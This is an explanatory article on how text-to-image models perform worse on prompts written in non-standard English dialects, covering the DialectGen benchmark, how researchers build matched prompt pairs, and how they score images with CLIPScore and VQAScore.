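# Performance gaps between standard and non-standard English dialects in text-to-image generation

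## English dialects and how an image generator reads a prompt

Text-to-image models turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many of them work less well when the prompt contains a word from a variety of English other than standard American. For example, "a man selling brinjal" means the same as "a man selling eggplant", because brinjal is the Indian English word for eggplant. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) tested 17 image and video generators on pairs like this one, and models that drew the American version correctly often failed on the other. FLUX.1 dev, a large model from the company Black Forest Labs, did not draw eggplants when the word was brinjal. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller open model, also struggled. After the researchers retrained part of it on dialect prompts, it sometimes drew the right colour but no eggplant, as in pictures of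 a man selling purple pastries or a man in a purple shirt holding vegetables.

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from comparing the pictures produced by matched pairs of prompts, which have the same meaning but are written one in Standard American English (SAE) and one in a dialect. On short prompts, replacing one SAE word with its dialect equivalent lowered human ratings of how well the picture fitted the request by 20 to 39 percent, depending on the image model.

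### What a dialect is

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or social group, with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. In this sense, everyone speaks a dialect, including newsreaders. Among dialects, *DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sociolects, which belong to social groups, from ethnolects, which belong to ethnic groups. African American English is a dialect, a sociolect and an ethnolect.

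Linguists regard dialects as complete systems because their speakers follow rules, though these differ from the rules of the standard variety. In African American English, an unchanged "be" marks something that happens often. "A person who be camping in the winter" describes someone who camps every winter, not someone camping for the first time tonight. Many people still consider such sentences careless English, and some software reflects this belief. All 19 language models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated text in this dialect as less professional in tone than text in Standard American English, although the lower ratings have no linguistic basis.

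Dialects can use different words for the same thing, such as "brinjal" and "eggplant", or different grammar, as in "be camping". An image generator receives typed text, so pronunciation matters little unless a writer spells a word as it sounds ("sittin'" for "sitting"). The dialogue generator in *DialectLLM* (2026) therefore varies vocabulary, spelling and grammar.

Vocabulary seems to matter far more than grammar for getting the right object into the picture. Zhou and colleagues used an automatic converter to give 300 SAE prompts African American grammar, then scored three image generators on the results. The scores fell by at most 1.5 percent, while dialect words lowered the same models' scores by 23 to 31 percent. The comparison is rough, because one of the converter's example sentences, "Mom brin rice give me", contains none of the nine African American constructions that Williams and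 colleagues took from an atlas of English varieties. Still, the difference is large, and it is why the DialectGen prompts change words but not grammar.

### The varieties in the tests

SAE is the reference variety in these tests. Some researchers, Williams and colleagues among them, call it Mainstream American English. Either name picks out the variety that American society favours, and neither implies that it is more correct. Zhou and colleagues compare five other varieties with it:

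| Variety | Abbreviation | Dialect word | SAE word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African American English | AAE | kicks | sneakers |
| British English | BrE | loo | bathroom |
| Chicano English | ChE | carnal | brother |
| Indian English | InE | brinjal | eggplant |
| Singaporean English | SgE | sotong | squid |

The research papers call such a dialect word a "lexeme". Some of these words also have a different meaning in SAE, where kicks are blows with the foot and carnal means bodily. Others, such as brinjal and sotong, have no competing SAE meaning. A word with more than one meaning is polysemous, and in this field the term usually refers to a word with one meaning in the dialect and another in SAE. In AAE, for example, a whip can be a car. DALL-E Mini, a small open model, missed that meaning in "a man driving his whip", although a whip in the SAE sense cannot be driven. Zhou and colleagues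 found that models tend to draw the SAE meaning even where the rest of the prompt makes it very unlikely.

ChE stands for Chicano English, a variety that developed in Mexican American communities, and not for Chinese English. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), a study of safety filters, uses the clearer abbreviation ChcE. It also uses AAVE instead of AAE, and tests Jamaican English but not British English. No image-generation test of Chinese English appears to exist, so the size of any gap for that variety is unknown. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) compares 18 image models on Chinese and English prompts, but this comparison of two languages does not show how the models handle the English of Chinese speakers.

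### From prompt to picture

A prompt can pass through five stages before it becomes a picture: rewriting, a safety check, splitting into tokens, text encoding and image decoding. The first two vary by service.

Commercial systems often use a language model to expand, translate or otherwise edit the prompt before generating an image. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Users typically cannot turn it off, and they can see the revised prompt through the programming interface but not on the website. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, regardless of the original language. Rewriting may therefore remove a dialect word before the prompt reaches the image model, and anyone who tests a commercial service through its website is testing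 the rewriter and the image model together. Some open models, such as SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 dev, have no built-in rewriter, so Urman and colleagues gave them both original and revised prompts to isolate the effect of rewriting. The newer ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode" that can reason about a basic prompt and search the web, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), so in principle it could look up a dialect word such as brinjal.

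A safety filter determines whether a request may go ahead, and large services have several. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a first check by a language model, which can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. A second model monitors the text and images that go into the image tool and inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI does not specify where rewriting falls among these checks. This matters for dialect because a filter may be checking either the user's own words or a rewritten version of them.

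Other safeguards act while the system generates the image. Kim and colleagues tested PromptGuard, which attaches a learned safety instruction to the encoded prompt, and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image away from harmful content as it forms. With either, the user still gets an image, but it may differ from what the prompt described.

Next, the software splits the prompt into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. Each token has a number in a fixed list. The encoder in Stable Diffusion accepts only 77 tokens. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) gives this limit as a reason why later designers chose other encoders. A six-word test prompt fits easily, but a rewritten prompt may be too long. Splitting alone does not harm a word's meaning, since the fragments of "brinjal" still spell the word.

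The text encoder is a neural network that turns the tokens into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which guide the drawing. At this stage, "brinjal" may or may not get numbers similar to those for "eggplant". Encoders vary between image generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses one called CLIP, and the larger Stable Diffusion XL adds a second of the same type. Imagen and PixArt use T5-XXL, a network with 4.7 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside it). A model called Sana uses Gemma 2, a full language model, so a finding about the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not hold for Sana.

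The image decoder produces the picture from the encoder's output. In systems like Stable Diffusion, it starts with a compressed image of random noise and removes a little of the noise at each of many steps. A final network then expands the result into a full picture. The text guides the steps through cross-attention, a mechanism that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, added to this design. Cross-attention links regions of the emerging picture to individual tokens. In an example from *CoCoNO* (2024), a study of how the starting noise affects the result, the links for the tokens "cow" and "buffalo" are strongest where those animals appear.

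Technical papers such as CoCoNO use "decoder" to mean only the last network, which expands the image. Zhou and colleagues use it to mean everything after the text encoder. Their broader sense is more useful for studying dialect because it leaves two components to examine when a word loses its meaning, the text encoder and the decoder. Because of the random noise, the same prompt yields a different picture each time. One bad picture of a brinjal therefore proves little, so testers generate several.

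### The shared space of CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how researchers trained them on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Both networks output lists of numbers of the same length. Each list is like a position on a map, but with hundreds of dimensions instead of two. Captions and pictures share the map, so we can measure how far a caption is from a picture.

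The training works by matching. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), a textbook account, describes a batch of N pictures with their N captions, which allows N × N pairings. With three pictures there are nine pairings, of which three are right. Training adjusts both networks so that the right pairs move together on the map and the wrong ones move apart. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a text position t and an image position v it is

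cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|),

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To get a single position for a whole prompt, CLIP takes the numbers at the marker that closes the token sequence and converts them into map coordinates. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, draws on the numbers for all the tokens.

The model learns to match words with images from captions, not from a dictionary. "Eggplant" lies near pictures of eggplants because many captions paired the two, and "brinjal" will lie there only if enough captions paired it with such pictures too. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of a related dataset, points out that the original training set is unreleased, so outsiders cannot simply count these captions.

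Kim and colleagues had a language model translate SAE prompts into five dialects and compared the prompts' CLIP positions before and after. For harmless prompts, the similarity was 0.75 in Indian English and 0.61 in Chicano English. Two SAE prompts from the same category but with different meanings had a similarity of 0.56. Kim and colleagues take the higher figures as a sign that the meaning survived translation. But 0.61 is not much above 0.56, which shows how far a change of dialect can move a prompt even when a human reader would take it to mean the same.

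Researchers also use CLIP embeddings to score an image by how close its embedding is to its caption's, and to retrain text encoders by moving a dialect prompt's embedding closer to that of its SAE counterpart.

### Three effects of dialect

Dialect can change what the user gets in three ways. The model may draw the wrong thing, as it does with "brinjal". It may draw the right scene with different people in it. When Williams and colleagues changed only the grammar of a prompt, for example from "a person who is about to break a house of legos" to "a person who finna break a house of legos", Stable Diffusion 1.4 tended to draw people with darker skin. The service may also block or alter the request. One open-source filter in Kim and colleagues' study passed an SAE prompt for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it but flagged the AAE version as toxic.

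A test for one of these effects can easily miss the others. A score for how well a picture matches its caption will not reflect a change in the person's skin tone, because a picture of a darker-skinned person breaking the lego house fits the caption as well as a picture of anyone else breaking it. The score also cannot be applied to blocked requests, because they produce no picture.

Confusing the effects also makes compatible studies seem to disagree. Two teams tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 but measured different things. Kim and colleagues checked whether dialect prompts led it to produce more sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe pictures. They found only small shifts and concluded that the image generator itself is "largely dialect-agnostic". Zhou and colleagues asked people whether its pictures showed what the prompt described, and dialect lowered the ratings by 28 percent on short prompts.

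## Writing matched prompts in two dialects

A matched pair is a controlled comparison in which only the wording changes, so a consistent difference between the pictures must come from the wording. This holds only if the two prompts mean the same thing. Suppose a tester pairs the British prompt "a woman playing football" with "a woman playing soccer". A model that draws an American football player has interpreted "football" as most Americans would. The picture will still score badly, because Zhou and colleagues grade every picture against the SAE prompt, even when it came from the dialect prompt. The low score then looks like a failure of the model, although the fault is in the pair. A pair can also understate the gap if its prompts barely differ, because the model then has little to get wrong.

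Pairing also removes differences in subject. Some scenes are harder to draw than others, so a set of AAE prompts about cars and a set of SAE prompts about kitchens would get different scores even if dialect had no effect. The dialect experiment in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* avoided this problem by using 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages. The main analysis compared each AAE text only with its own SAE counterpart, so content that was rated poorly in both versions would not be mistaken for an effect of dialect.

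Researchers write the dialect version of a prompt in four main ways: replacing words using a list, applying grammar rules with software, asking a native speaker to write it, or having a language model translate.

### Word lists

The simplest method is to replace every word in an SAE prompt that has a dialect equivalent on a list. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) did this in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), a comparison of 26 image generators. Dialect was a small part of the comparison, included under fairness. They took captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with written descriptions, and converted them word by word to AAE. In their example, "A birthday cake explicit in nature makes a gurl laugh", the conversion changed only "girl" to "gurl".

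At least five people rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the description. Around half of the models scored lower on the captions converted to AAE. Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned on artistic images, lost 0.25 points, which Lee and colleagues cite as one of the larger drops. DALL-E Mini had the smallest gap. When the captions contained typing errors instead, no model lost more than 0.2 points, so AAE seemed to lower scores about as much as typing errors did.

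The word list probably explains why the effect was so small. Lee and colleagues followed the procedure of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which uses a list of 1,988 word pairs from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for language models. When Ziems and colleagues applied the list to eight sets of test questions, it altered 50 to 90 percent of the items in seven sets and 2 percent in the eighth. But many of the pairs are respellings, such as "wit" for "with", "da" for "the" and "sista" for "sister", so a caption with one of these still names the same objects in the same words. By contrast, human ratings of DALL-E Mini, which came out best in HEIM, fell 34 percent when Zhou and colleagues replaced the most important word of a short prompt.

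Not all the pairs on the list are synonyms either, because of how Ziems and colleagues made it. They trained word embeddings on tweets, so that words used in similar company received similar numbers. They then took a set S of known pairs, with embeddings x and y for the two words of each pair, and averaged the differences:

c = (1/|S|) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ).

The result, c, is a direction that leads from one variety to the other. They ranked new word pairs by how closely the difference between the two words aligned with c, kept 2,460 that passed a similarity threshold, and then removed mismatches such as "mom" and "gramps" by hand. Words that appear in similar contexts can differ in meaning, and the finished list still offers "def", short for "definitely", as a replacement for "probably". The software also ignores the sense in which a word is used, so it could change "printing press" to "printing mash"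 because the list pairs "press" with "mash".

The attraction of a word list is its price. Anyone can convert thousands of captions in seconds without consulting a speaker.

### Grammar rules

Software can also rewrite a sentence's grammar while leaving most of its vocabulary unchanged. *Multi-VALUE* (2022), the successor to VALUE, describes the best-known system. The system labels the parts of speech in an SAE sentence, works out which words depend on which, and then applies a series of rules, each with its own conditions. For example, a rule in the original VALUE turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera", but only when the object is indefinite, so "the camera" would stay the same. Multi-VALUE takes its rules from an atlas in which linguists recorded 235 features of 75 varieties of English. *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German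 Varieties* (2024), which reuses the software, reports 118 rules for urban AAE.

The main advantage of these rules is that a tester can apply them one at a time to see which construction causes problems. Because the rules are meant to preserve meaning, the tester can also convert an existing set of questions and keep its answers.

Ziems and colleagues asked AAE speakers in Atlanta to check the original rules. Three people judged each of 2,556 converted sentences. Depending on the rule, a majority accepted 91 to 98 percent of the changes, but all three accepted only 58 to 85 percent. Some errors came from applying a rule too widely. AAE allows "Rolanda bed" for "Rolanda's bed", but a program that drops every possessive ending will also wrongly change the brand name Reese's Pieces.

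A converted sentence can follow the rules and still sound unnatural. In a later round, the speakers could confirm that a converted sentence was natural or write their own version. They wrote their own for 19 percent of the sentences in one task and 48 percent in another. One likely reason is that the software applies a rule wherever it can, while people choose how many dialect features to use depending on who they are with and the occasion. Ziems and colleagues warn that the density of features may seem exaggerated.

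A more basic objection for image generation is that these rules mostly change parts of the sentence that matter little to the picture. Zhou and colleagues, for example, convert "A chair that can be folded" into "A chair can be folded", and a picture of a folding chair suits both. This fits their finding that changing the grammar alone barely lowered the scores. Grammar rules are more useful for studying who appears in the picture than whether the right object appears.

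### Native speakers

A person who speaks both dialects can rewrite the whole prompt as they would naturally say it, and will notice if the meaning changes. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), AAE speakers rewrote about 1,200 reasoning problems used to test language models. Williams and colleagues also wrote their grammar pairs by hand.

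The drawbacks are cost and loss of control. Collections made by hand tend to be small. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) lists one with 346 AAE texts and another with 2,019 tweets. A speaker may change vocabulary, grammar and spelling in the same sentence, so the tester cannot tell which change made the image worse. Speakers also differ from one another. Ziems and colleagues found that their judges disagreed more about what people could acceptably say in a given setting than about grammar.

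It is not clear how much natural wording changes the result. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that artificial AAE understates the dialect's real effect on language models, but Ziems and colleagues found similar losses with both kinds of text. They tested how well two models judged whether film reviews were positive, one of them trained on both varieties. The other was 1.5 points less accurate than that model on artificial AAE and 1.2 points less accurate on sentences that speakers had checked. This is weak evidence against the argument, because 68 percent of the checked sentences were artificial ones that speakers had approved without changes. Neither result concerns image generation.

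### Translation by a language model

A language model can rewrite whole sentences, as a speaker does, with little more effort than a word list takes. *EnDive* (2025) tested five language models with such translations and reports consistent gaps between SAE and dialect. Kim and colleagues made their safety-filter prompts in a similar way. However, the model may not know the dialect. When Zhou and colleagues had language models translate dialect prompts into SAE, "A photo of the matha", which in Indian English means a photo of a monastery, became "a photo of the math".

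Back-translation is a common check, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used it for its REAL-AAE collection. The collection started with 17,495 tweets from accounts that earlier researchers had identified as African American from location and network data. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE. If the second AAE text matches the original, the meaning has probably survived both steps. The average similarity was 0.95 on an automatic measure where 1 is a perfect match. Only 16 tweets dropped out, ten of them because Gemini's safety filter blocked them.

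Three native speakers also checked 2,000 examples. In 91.3 percent of cases, all three gave the same answer on whether the AAE and SAE texts had the same meaning. This agreement rate can differ from how often they found the translation correct. They agreed less often, in 79.6 percent of cases, on whether the back-translated AAE sounded natural.

Back-translation can miss words that were never translated, which is a particular problem for dialect words, so someone who knows the dialect still has to read the pairs. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, the translator turned "a woman getting help from the dai" into "a woman receiving help from the dai", although "dai" means midwife. Translating this back into Indian English would very likely return "dai" again, and the pair would pass with a nearly perfect score despite the untranslated key word.

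REAL-AAE starts with AAE sentences that people wrote for their own purposes and uses a machine to produce the SAE versions, whereas most other methods start with SAE and imitate the dialect. This approach is worth copying, but tests of image generation would need a different source of natural text, because tweets seldom describe a scene to draw.

### Building DialectGen

Zhou and colleagues combined several of these methods. They took words from dictionaries, used a language model to write the sentences, and had dialect speakers remove the bad pairs.

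They began with 1,126 dialect words and their definitions, taken from sources that included the regional entries of the Oxford English Dictionary and specialised dictionaries of African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They name no dictionary devoted to Chicano English. They removed words that might be derogatory and words for things that have no SAE name. They then read the definition of each remaining word and assigned it an SAE equivalent.

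Next, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o to write prompts describing a visible scene in which the SAE word was the central object, the main action or a prominent feature. This avoids the weakness of HEIM, where the changed word could be as minor as "with". For each word, GPT-4o wrote concise prompts of about six words or fewer, such as "brand new sneakers", and detailed prompts of about nine or more, such as "a little girl wearing a pair of stylish white sneakers". The detailed prompts give a model more clues to an unfamiliar word. Zhou and colleagues then replaced the SAE word with the dialect word and changed nothing else, so "brand new sneakers" became "brand new kicks". This gave them 6,552 prompts, or 3,276 pairs.

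Zhou and colleagues recruited the speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each candidate stated which dialect they spoke, then took a quiz adapted from Multi-VALUE. The quiz presents ten sentences, such as "It's only five mile away", and asks whether each is possible in the candidate's own English. Software matches the answers to one of 77 varieties. They accepted a candidate only if the quiz result agreed with the stated dialect.

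Two speakers then judged each pair independently by answering two questions:

1. Does the dialect prompt make sense in the dialect, and does it mean exactly the same as the SAE prompt?
2. Is the dialect prompt ambiguous, with another reasonable interpretation in SAE?

A pair survived only if both speakers answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. "I don't know" counted against it.

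One example pair is "a man driving his whip" and "a man driving his car". The first prompt makes sense in AAE and means the same as the second, so the answer to the first question is yes. Nobody can drive a whip in the SAE sense, so the prompt has no other reasonable interpretation. The answer to the second question is therefore no, and the pair stays.

"A woman playing football" and "a woman playing soccer" also pass the first question, because football means soccer in British English. But an American could reasonably picture a woman playing American football, so the answer to the second question is yes and the pair is excluded, even though the British prompt is correct English. The instructions to the speakers included both of these examples.

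The speakers rejected 35.9 percent of the material, leaving 2,100 pairs. Zhou and colleagues added 432 prompts that use polysemous words in their SAE sense, such as "a leather whip on a table". These prompts, which have no dialect counterpart, test whether a model retrained to draw cars for "whip" can still draw a whip.

### Weak points in the pairs

Only 17 people did the checking, about three for each of the five dialects. Eight were from North America, six from Asia and three from Europe. Slang varies a great deal between regions and generations, so a few people cannot represent everyone who shares a dialect. The entry quiz does not help much because it tests grammar, whereas the task was about vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues estimate that each judgement took around 12 seconds, a short time for two questions, though the speakers had no time limit and could change their answers later.

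Every dialect prompt was made by swapping one word in an SAE prompt, so it may not reflect how a dialect speaker would ask for the picture. Changing a single word helps trace the cause of a failure, but a real prompt may contain several dialect words. Zhou and colleagues tested such prompts with 100 new Indian English pairs. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, one dialect word lowered the automatic score by 37 percent, and two or three lowered it by 58 percent. The main dataset may therefore underestimate the difficulty for people who use more dialect words.

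The matched-pair method also cannot test dialect words with no SAE equivalent, because there is no SAE prompt to compare against. Many dialects have such words for foods, clothes and ceremonies that Americans do not have, and speakers may well want pictures of these things.

Other problems are visible in the dataset that Zhou and colleagues have made public. The first 100 rows, all from AAE, include several pairs that a careful tester would question:

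| Dialect prompt | SAE prompt | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a lil dog | a little dog | The words differ mainly in spelling |
| me and my large crew | me and my large friends | A large group has become a group of large people |
| a purple drop | a purple convertible car | In SAE this is a drop of purple liquid |
| bags of dough | bags of money | In SAE these are bags of bread dough |
| a broken piece | a broken gun | Almost any fragment would fit |
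| dirty glass | dirty mirror | A drinking glass or a window would fit |
| a guy holla at his homie | a guy holler at his close friend | Two dialect words have changed |

The spelling pairs are valid, since *DialectLLM* counts spelling as one of the three parts of written dialect, but they are easy. They account for 12 of the 100 rows, six with "lil" and six with "holla", and probably make the AAE gap look smaller. The ambiguous pairs have the opposite effect, because a model can lose points for an interpretation that most SAE speakers would share. Under the rule for the second question, "a purple drop" should have been excluded along with "football". For "bags of dough", the dataset itself gives "bags filled with bread dough" as an example of the SAE sense. How far these effects cancel out is unknown.

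In these rows, the 16 words with complete entries have six short prompts each. For example, "drop" appears as a modern drop, a luxury drop and a sporty drop. If every word has six short prompts and six detailed ones, the 2,100 pairs come from only about 175 dialect words, or around 35 per dialect. One badly chosen word would then affect a dozen pairs. Anyone who calculates a margin of error should therefore treat the words, rather than the prompts, as the independent cases.

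The dataset marks which words are polysemous, so a tester can score them separately and see how much of the gap they produce. The labels need checking first, because "kicks" is not marked as polysemous even though it has an ordinary meaning in SAE. It would also help to have new speakers of each dialect reread the short prompts, which give the fewest clues to the intended sense. The tester could then report the gap with and without the pairs those speakers reject.

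## Scoring the images and calculating the gap

After a model generates images for both prompts of a pair, the tester scores how well each image matches the request. People can do this, but Zhou and colleagues had thousands of prompts and 17 models, so they relied mainly on two automatic alignment scores, CLIPScore and VQAScore. Both take a text and an image and return a higher number the better the two match. Neither needs a reference image, which is useful because there is no single correct picture of, for example, a man selling eggplant.

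### CLIPScore

CLIPScore measures how close a text and a picture lie on CLIP's shared map. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions that software had written for photographs. Researchers on image generation use it the other way round, to grade pictures. For a text embedding c and an image embedding v,

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

The maximum sets a negative cosine to zero, although Hessel and colleagues never observed one. The raw cosines ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1. The CLIPScores in the DialectGen tables lie between 17 and 32, so they appear to be raw cosines multiplied by 100, without the factor of 2.5. Including that factor would make every drop in points 2.5 times as large, but it would not change the percentage drops, because a constant factor cancels out.

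The method is fast, scoring about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. It is also fairly good at detecting a wrong object, the usual failure with dialect words. When Hessel and colleagues compared true captions with copies that had one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore rated the true caption higher 87 percent of the time.

CLIPScore is much worse at judging relations between objects. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words, so it confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". On Winoground, a test made of captions like these, CLIPScore picked the right captions in 27.8 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

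### VQAScore

Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore as a replacement. It uses a visual question answering (VQA) model, a network that answers written questions about pictures. Software inserts the text into a fixed question, such as: Does this figure show "a man selling eggplant"? Please answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, q(t)),

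where i is the image, t is the text and q(t) is the question made from it. Using the probability instead of the answer itself allows for degrees. Two pictures might both get a "yes", one at 0.95 and the other at 0.6.

Many VQA models process the picture before taking the question into account. Lin and colleagues trained a model, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question affects how the network processes the picture. On Winoground and a similar test, VQAScore did two to five times as well as CLIPScore and other baselines. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) note in *DynEval* that VQAScore can still miss fine distortions and errors confined to a small part of the picture. That matters less here, since a missing eggplant is a large error.

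Any VQA model can compute a VQAScore, so two papers that report VQAScores may have used different models. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o because it separated the image generators better. Zhou and colleagues do not name the version of VQAScore they used, so it is safest to compare their scores only with one another.

### Why both pictures are scored against the SAE prompt

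Scoring each picture against the prompt that produced it works only if the scorer interprets the prompt correctly. If a model correctly draws eggplants for "a man selling brinjal" but the scorer does not connect "brinjal" with eggplants, the picture will get a low score. Conversely, a picture of a man holding a leather whip might score well for "a man driving his whip". The risk is greatest when CLIPScore grades Stable Diffusion 1.5, because both depend on CLIP and may misinterpret the same words.

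Automatic metrics for text already have this problem. In *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023) call a metric dialect-robust if it gives the same score to two texts that mean the same thing in different dialects. Almost no metric could pass this test, so they also used an easier one. They compared an American phrase, such as "as recently as April", with an Indian English version, "recently only in April", and with a phrase that has a different meaning, "as recently as May". A good metric should rate the Indian English version as closer to the original. Five established metrics did so in only 46 to 53 percent of the English cases, and none was reliably better than chance. The largest metric that Sun and colleagues trained reached 57 percent.

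The English test had only hundreds of examples, and these metrics compare one text with another, so the result is not direct evidence of how VQAScore handles dialect. It is still reason enough to avoid giving a scorer dialect prompts when an SAE version is available.

Zhou and colleagues therefore score both pictures against the SAE prompt. The scorer never receives the word "brinjal", and any trouble it has with "eggplant" affects both pictures. The human raters do not need to know the dialect either. But this method depends on the two prompts being true synonyms, as the "football" example showed.

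### The formulas

Let p be a matched pair, with SAE prompt pˢ and dialect prompt pᵈ. The image generator G draws n pictures for each prompt, starting from different random noise each time, and G(pˢ)ᵢ is the i-th picture drawn from the SAE prompt. A(t, x) is the alignment score of text t and picture x. The two scores for the pair are averages over the n pictures:

SAE(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ A(pˢ, G(pˢ)ᵢ)

Dialect(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ A(pˢ, G(pᵈ)ᵢ)

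The formulas differ only in which prompt the generator received. The scorer receives pˢ in both. The performance drop is the difference as a share of the SAE score:

Drop(p) = (SAE(p) − Dialect(p)) / SAE(p).

A drop of 0 means that the dialect word did not lower the score, a drop of 100 percent means that the dialect pictures scored zero, and a negative drop means that they scored higher than the SAE pictures. Some researchers report a ratio instead. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) divides the dialect score by the standard score, so a drop of 42 percent would appear there as 0.58.

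Anyone who reimplements the calculation should use the formula above. Zhou and colleagues also write the drop as a sum of the ratios for individual pictures, without dividing by n. With four pictures whose scores each fell by 40 percent, that sum would give a drop of 160 percent instead of 40 percent.

### A worked example

On short Indian English prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a mean VQAScore of 81.29 for the SAE pictures and 47.03 for the dialect pictures. (The tables multiply VQAScore by 100.) The difference is 34.26 points, and 34.26 / 81.29 = 0.4215, a drop of 42.15 percent. The same steps give the drops for the other dialects:

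| Dialect | SAE score | Dialect score | Fall in points | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAE | 77.41 | 62.31 | 15.10 | 19.51% |
| BrE | 79.47 | 72.59 | 6.88 | 8.66% |
| ChE | 79.37 | 50.40 | 28.97 | 36.50% |
| InE | 81.29 | 47.03 | 34.26 | 42.15% |
| SgE | 78.80 | 56.36 | 22.44 | 28.48% |

The overall figure for the model is the plain average of the five drops:

(19.51 + 8.66 + 36.50 + 42.15 + 28.48) / 5 = 27.06 percent.

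Each dialect counts equally in the average, however many speakers or test prompts it has. The average also depends on which dialects are tested, and would be 31.66 percent without British English.

The SAE scores vary slightly from row to row because each dialect has its own set of SAE prompts. Even on SAE prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores only about 80 out of 100. Dividing by the SAE score corrects for this general weakness, so the drop reflects only the effect of the dialect word.

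### Two ways to average

Zhou and colleagues describe calculating the drop for each pair and then averaging the drops. But their published figures follow from averaging the scores first and calculating one drop from the two averages, as in the example above. That method reproduces all five dialect figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if they had averaged the drops for each pair.

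The overall gap can depend on whether the percentage drops are averaged or the scores are averaged first. In one invented pair, the SAE score is 90 and the dialect score is 45, a drop of 50 percent. In another, the scores are 30 and 27, a drop of 10 percent. Averaging the drops gives 30 percent. Averaging the scores first gives 60 and 36, a drop of 40 percent.

Averaging the scores before calculating the drop gives more weight to scenes that the model draws well from the SAE prompt. This seems better, because we learn little about dialect from a pair if the model also fails on the SAE version. It is also more stable, because a few pairs with low SAE scores could distort an average of per-pair drops. For example, if the SAE picture scores 5 and its dialect counterpart scores 15, the drop for that pair is minus 200 percent. Testers should report which method they used, since readers can't tell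 from the final percentage.

### Checking the scores against people

To check the automatic scores, Zhou and colleagues had people rate 5 percent of the outputs. Three raters independently scored each one from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the SAE prompt. The researchers divided the ratings by 10 and applied the same drop formula. They then compared the human drops with the automatic ones using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. The correlation with the human drops was 0.968 for VQAScore and 0.924 for CLIPScore.

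These correlations across models show that a model with a large drop according to people also tends to have a large drop according to the metric, which is what a tester needs to rank models. But the CLIPScore correlation overstates how well CLIPScore ranks them. The calculation pools 36 results, from 18 model configurations each tested with short and detailed prompts. Detailed prompts reduce the drop on every measure, which raises the correlation. For short prompts alone, the correlation calculated from the published table is about 0.97 for VQAScore but only 0.79 for CLIPScore. DALL-E 2, for instance, had the largest drop of the 13 image configurations according to both people and VQAScore, but only the tenth largest according to CLIPScore.

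In *TIT-Score* (2025), a study of long prompts, VQAScore also came closer than CLIPScore to the human ranking of Gemini-2.5-flash-image. People ranked it second among the models, while VQAScore placed it third and CLIPScore ninth.

A metric can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still get the size of the drop wrong, for example by halving every drop. Checking the size requires comparing the percentages themselves, and VQAScore does well on this comparison. On short prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5's performance dropped 29.77 percent according to people, 27.06 percent by VQAScore and 10.32 percent by CLIPScore.

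It also doesn't show that the scores are accurate for individual pictures, because errors on single pictures can cancel out in an average over hundreds. Hessel and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.51 between CLIPScore and expert ratings of individual captions. A tester who wants to know which words fail should look at the pictures.

Two further gaps concern what people were asked to judge and which models they judged. Some dialect words name things tied to a culture, such as "ang pow", a Singaporean English term for a red packet. A rater or scorer given only "red packet" might accept a picture of any small red package. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which collected 10,911 human annotations from ten countries, found that existing metrics correlate poorly with human judgements of whether a picture meets cultural expectations.

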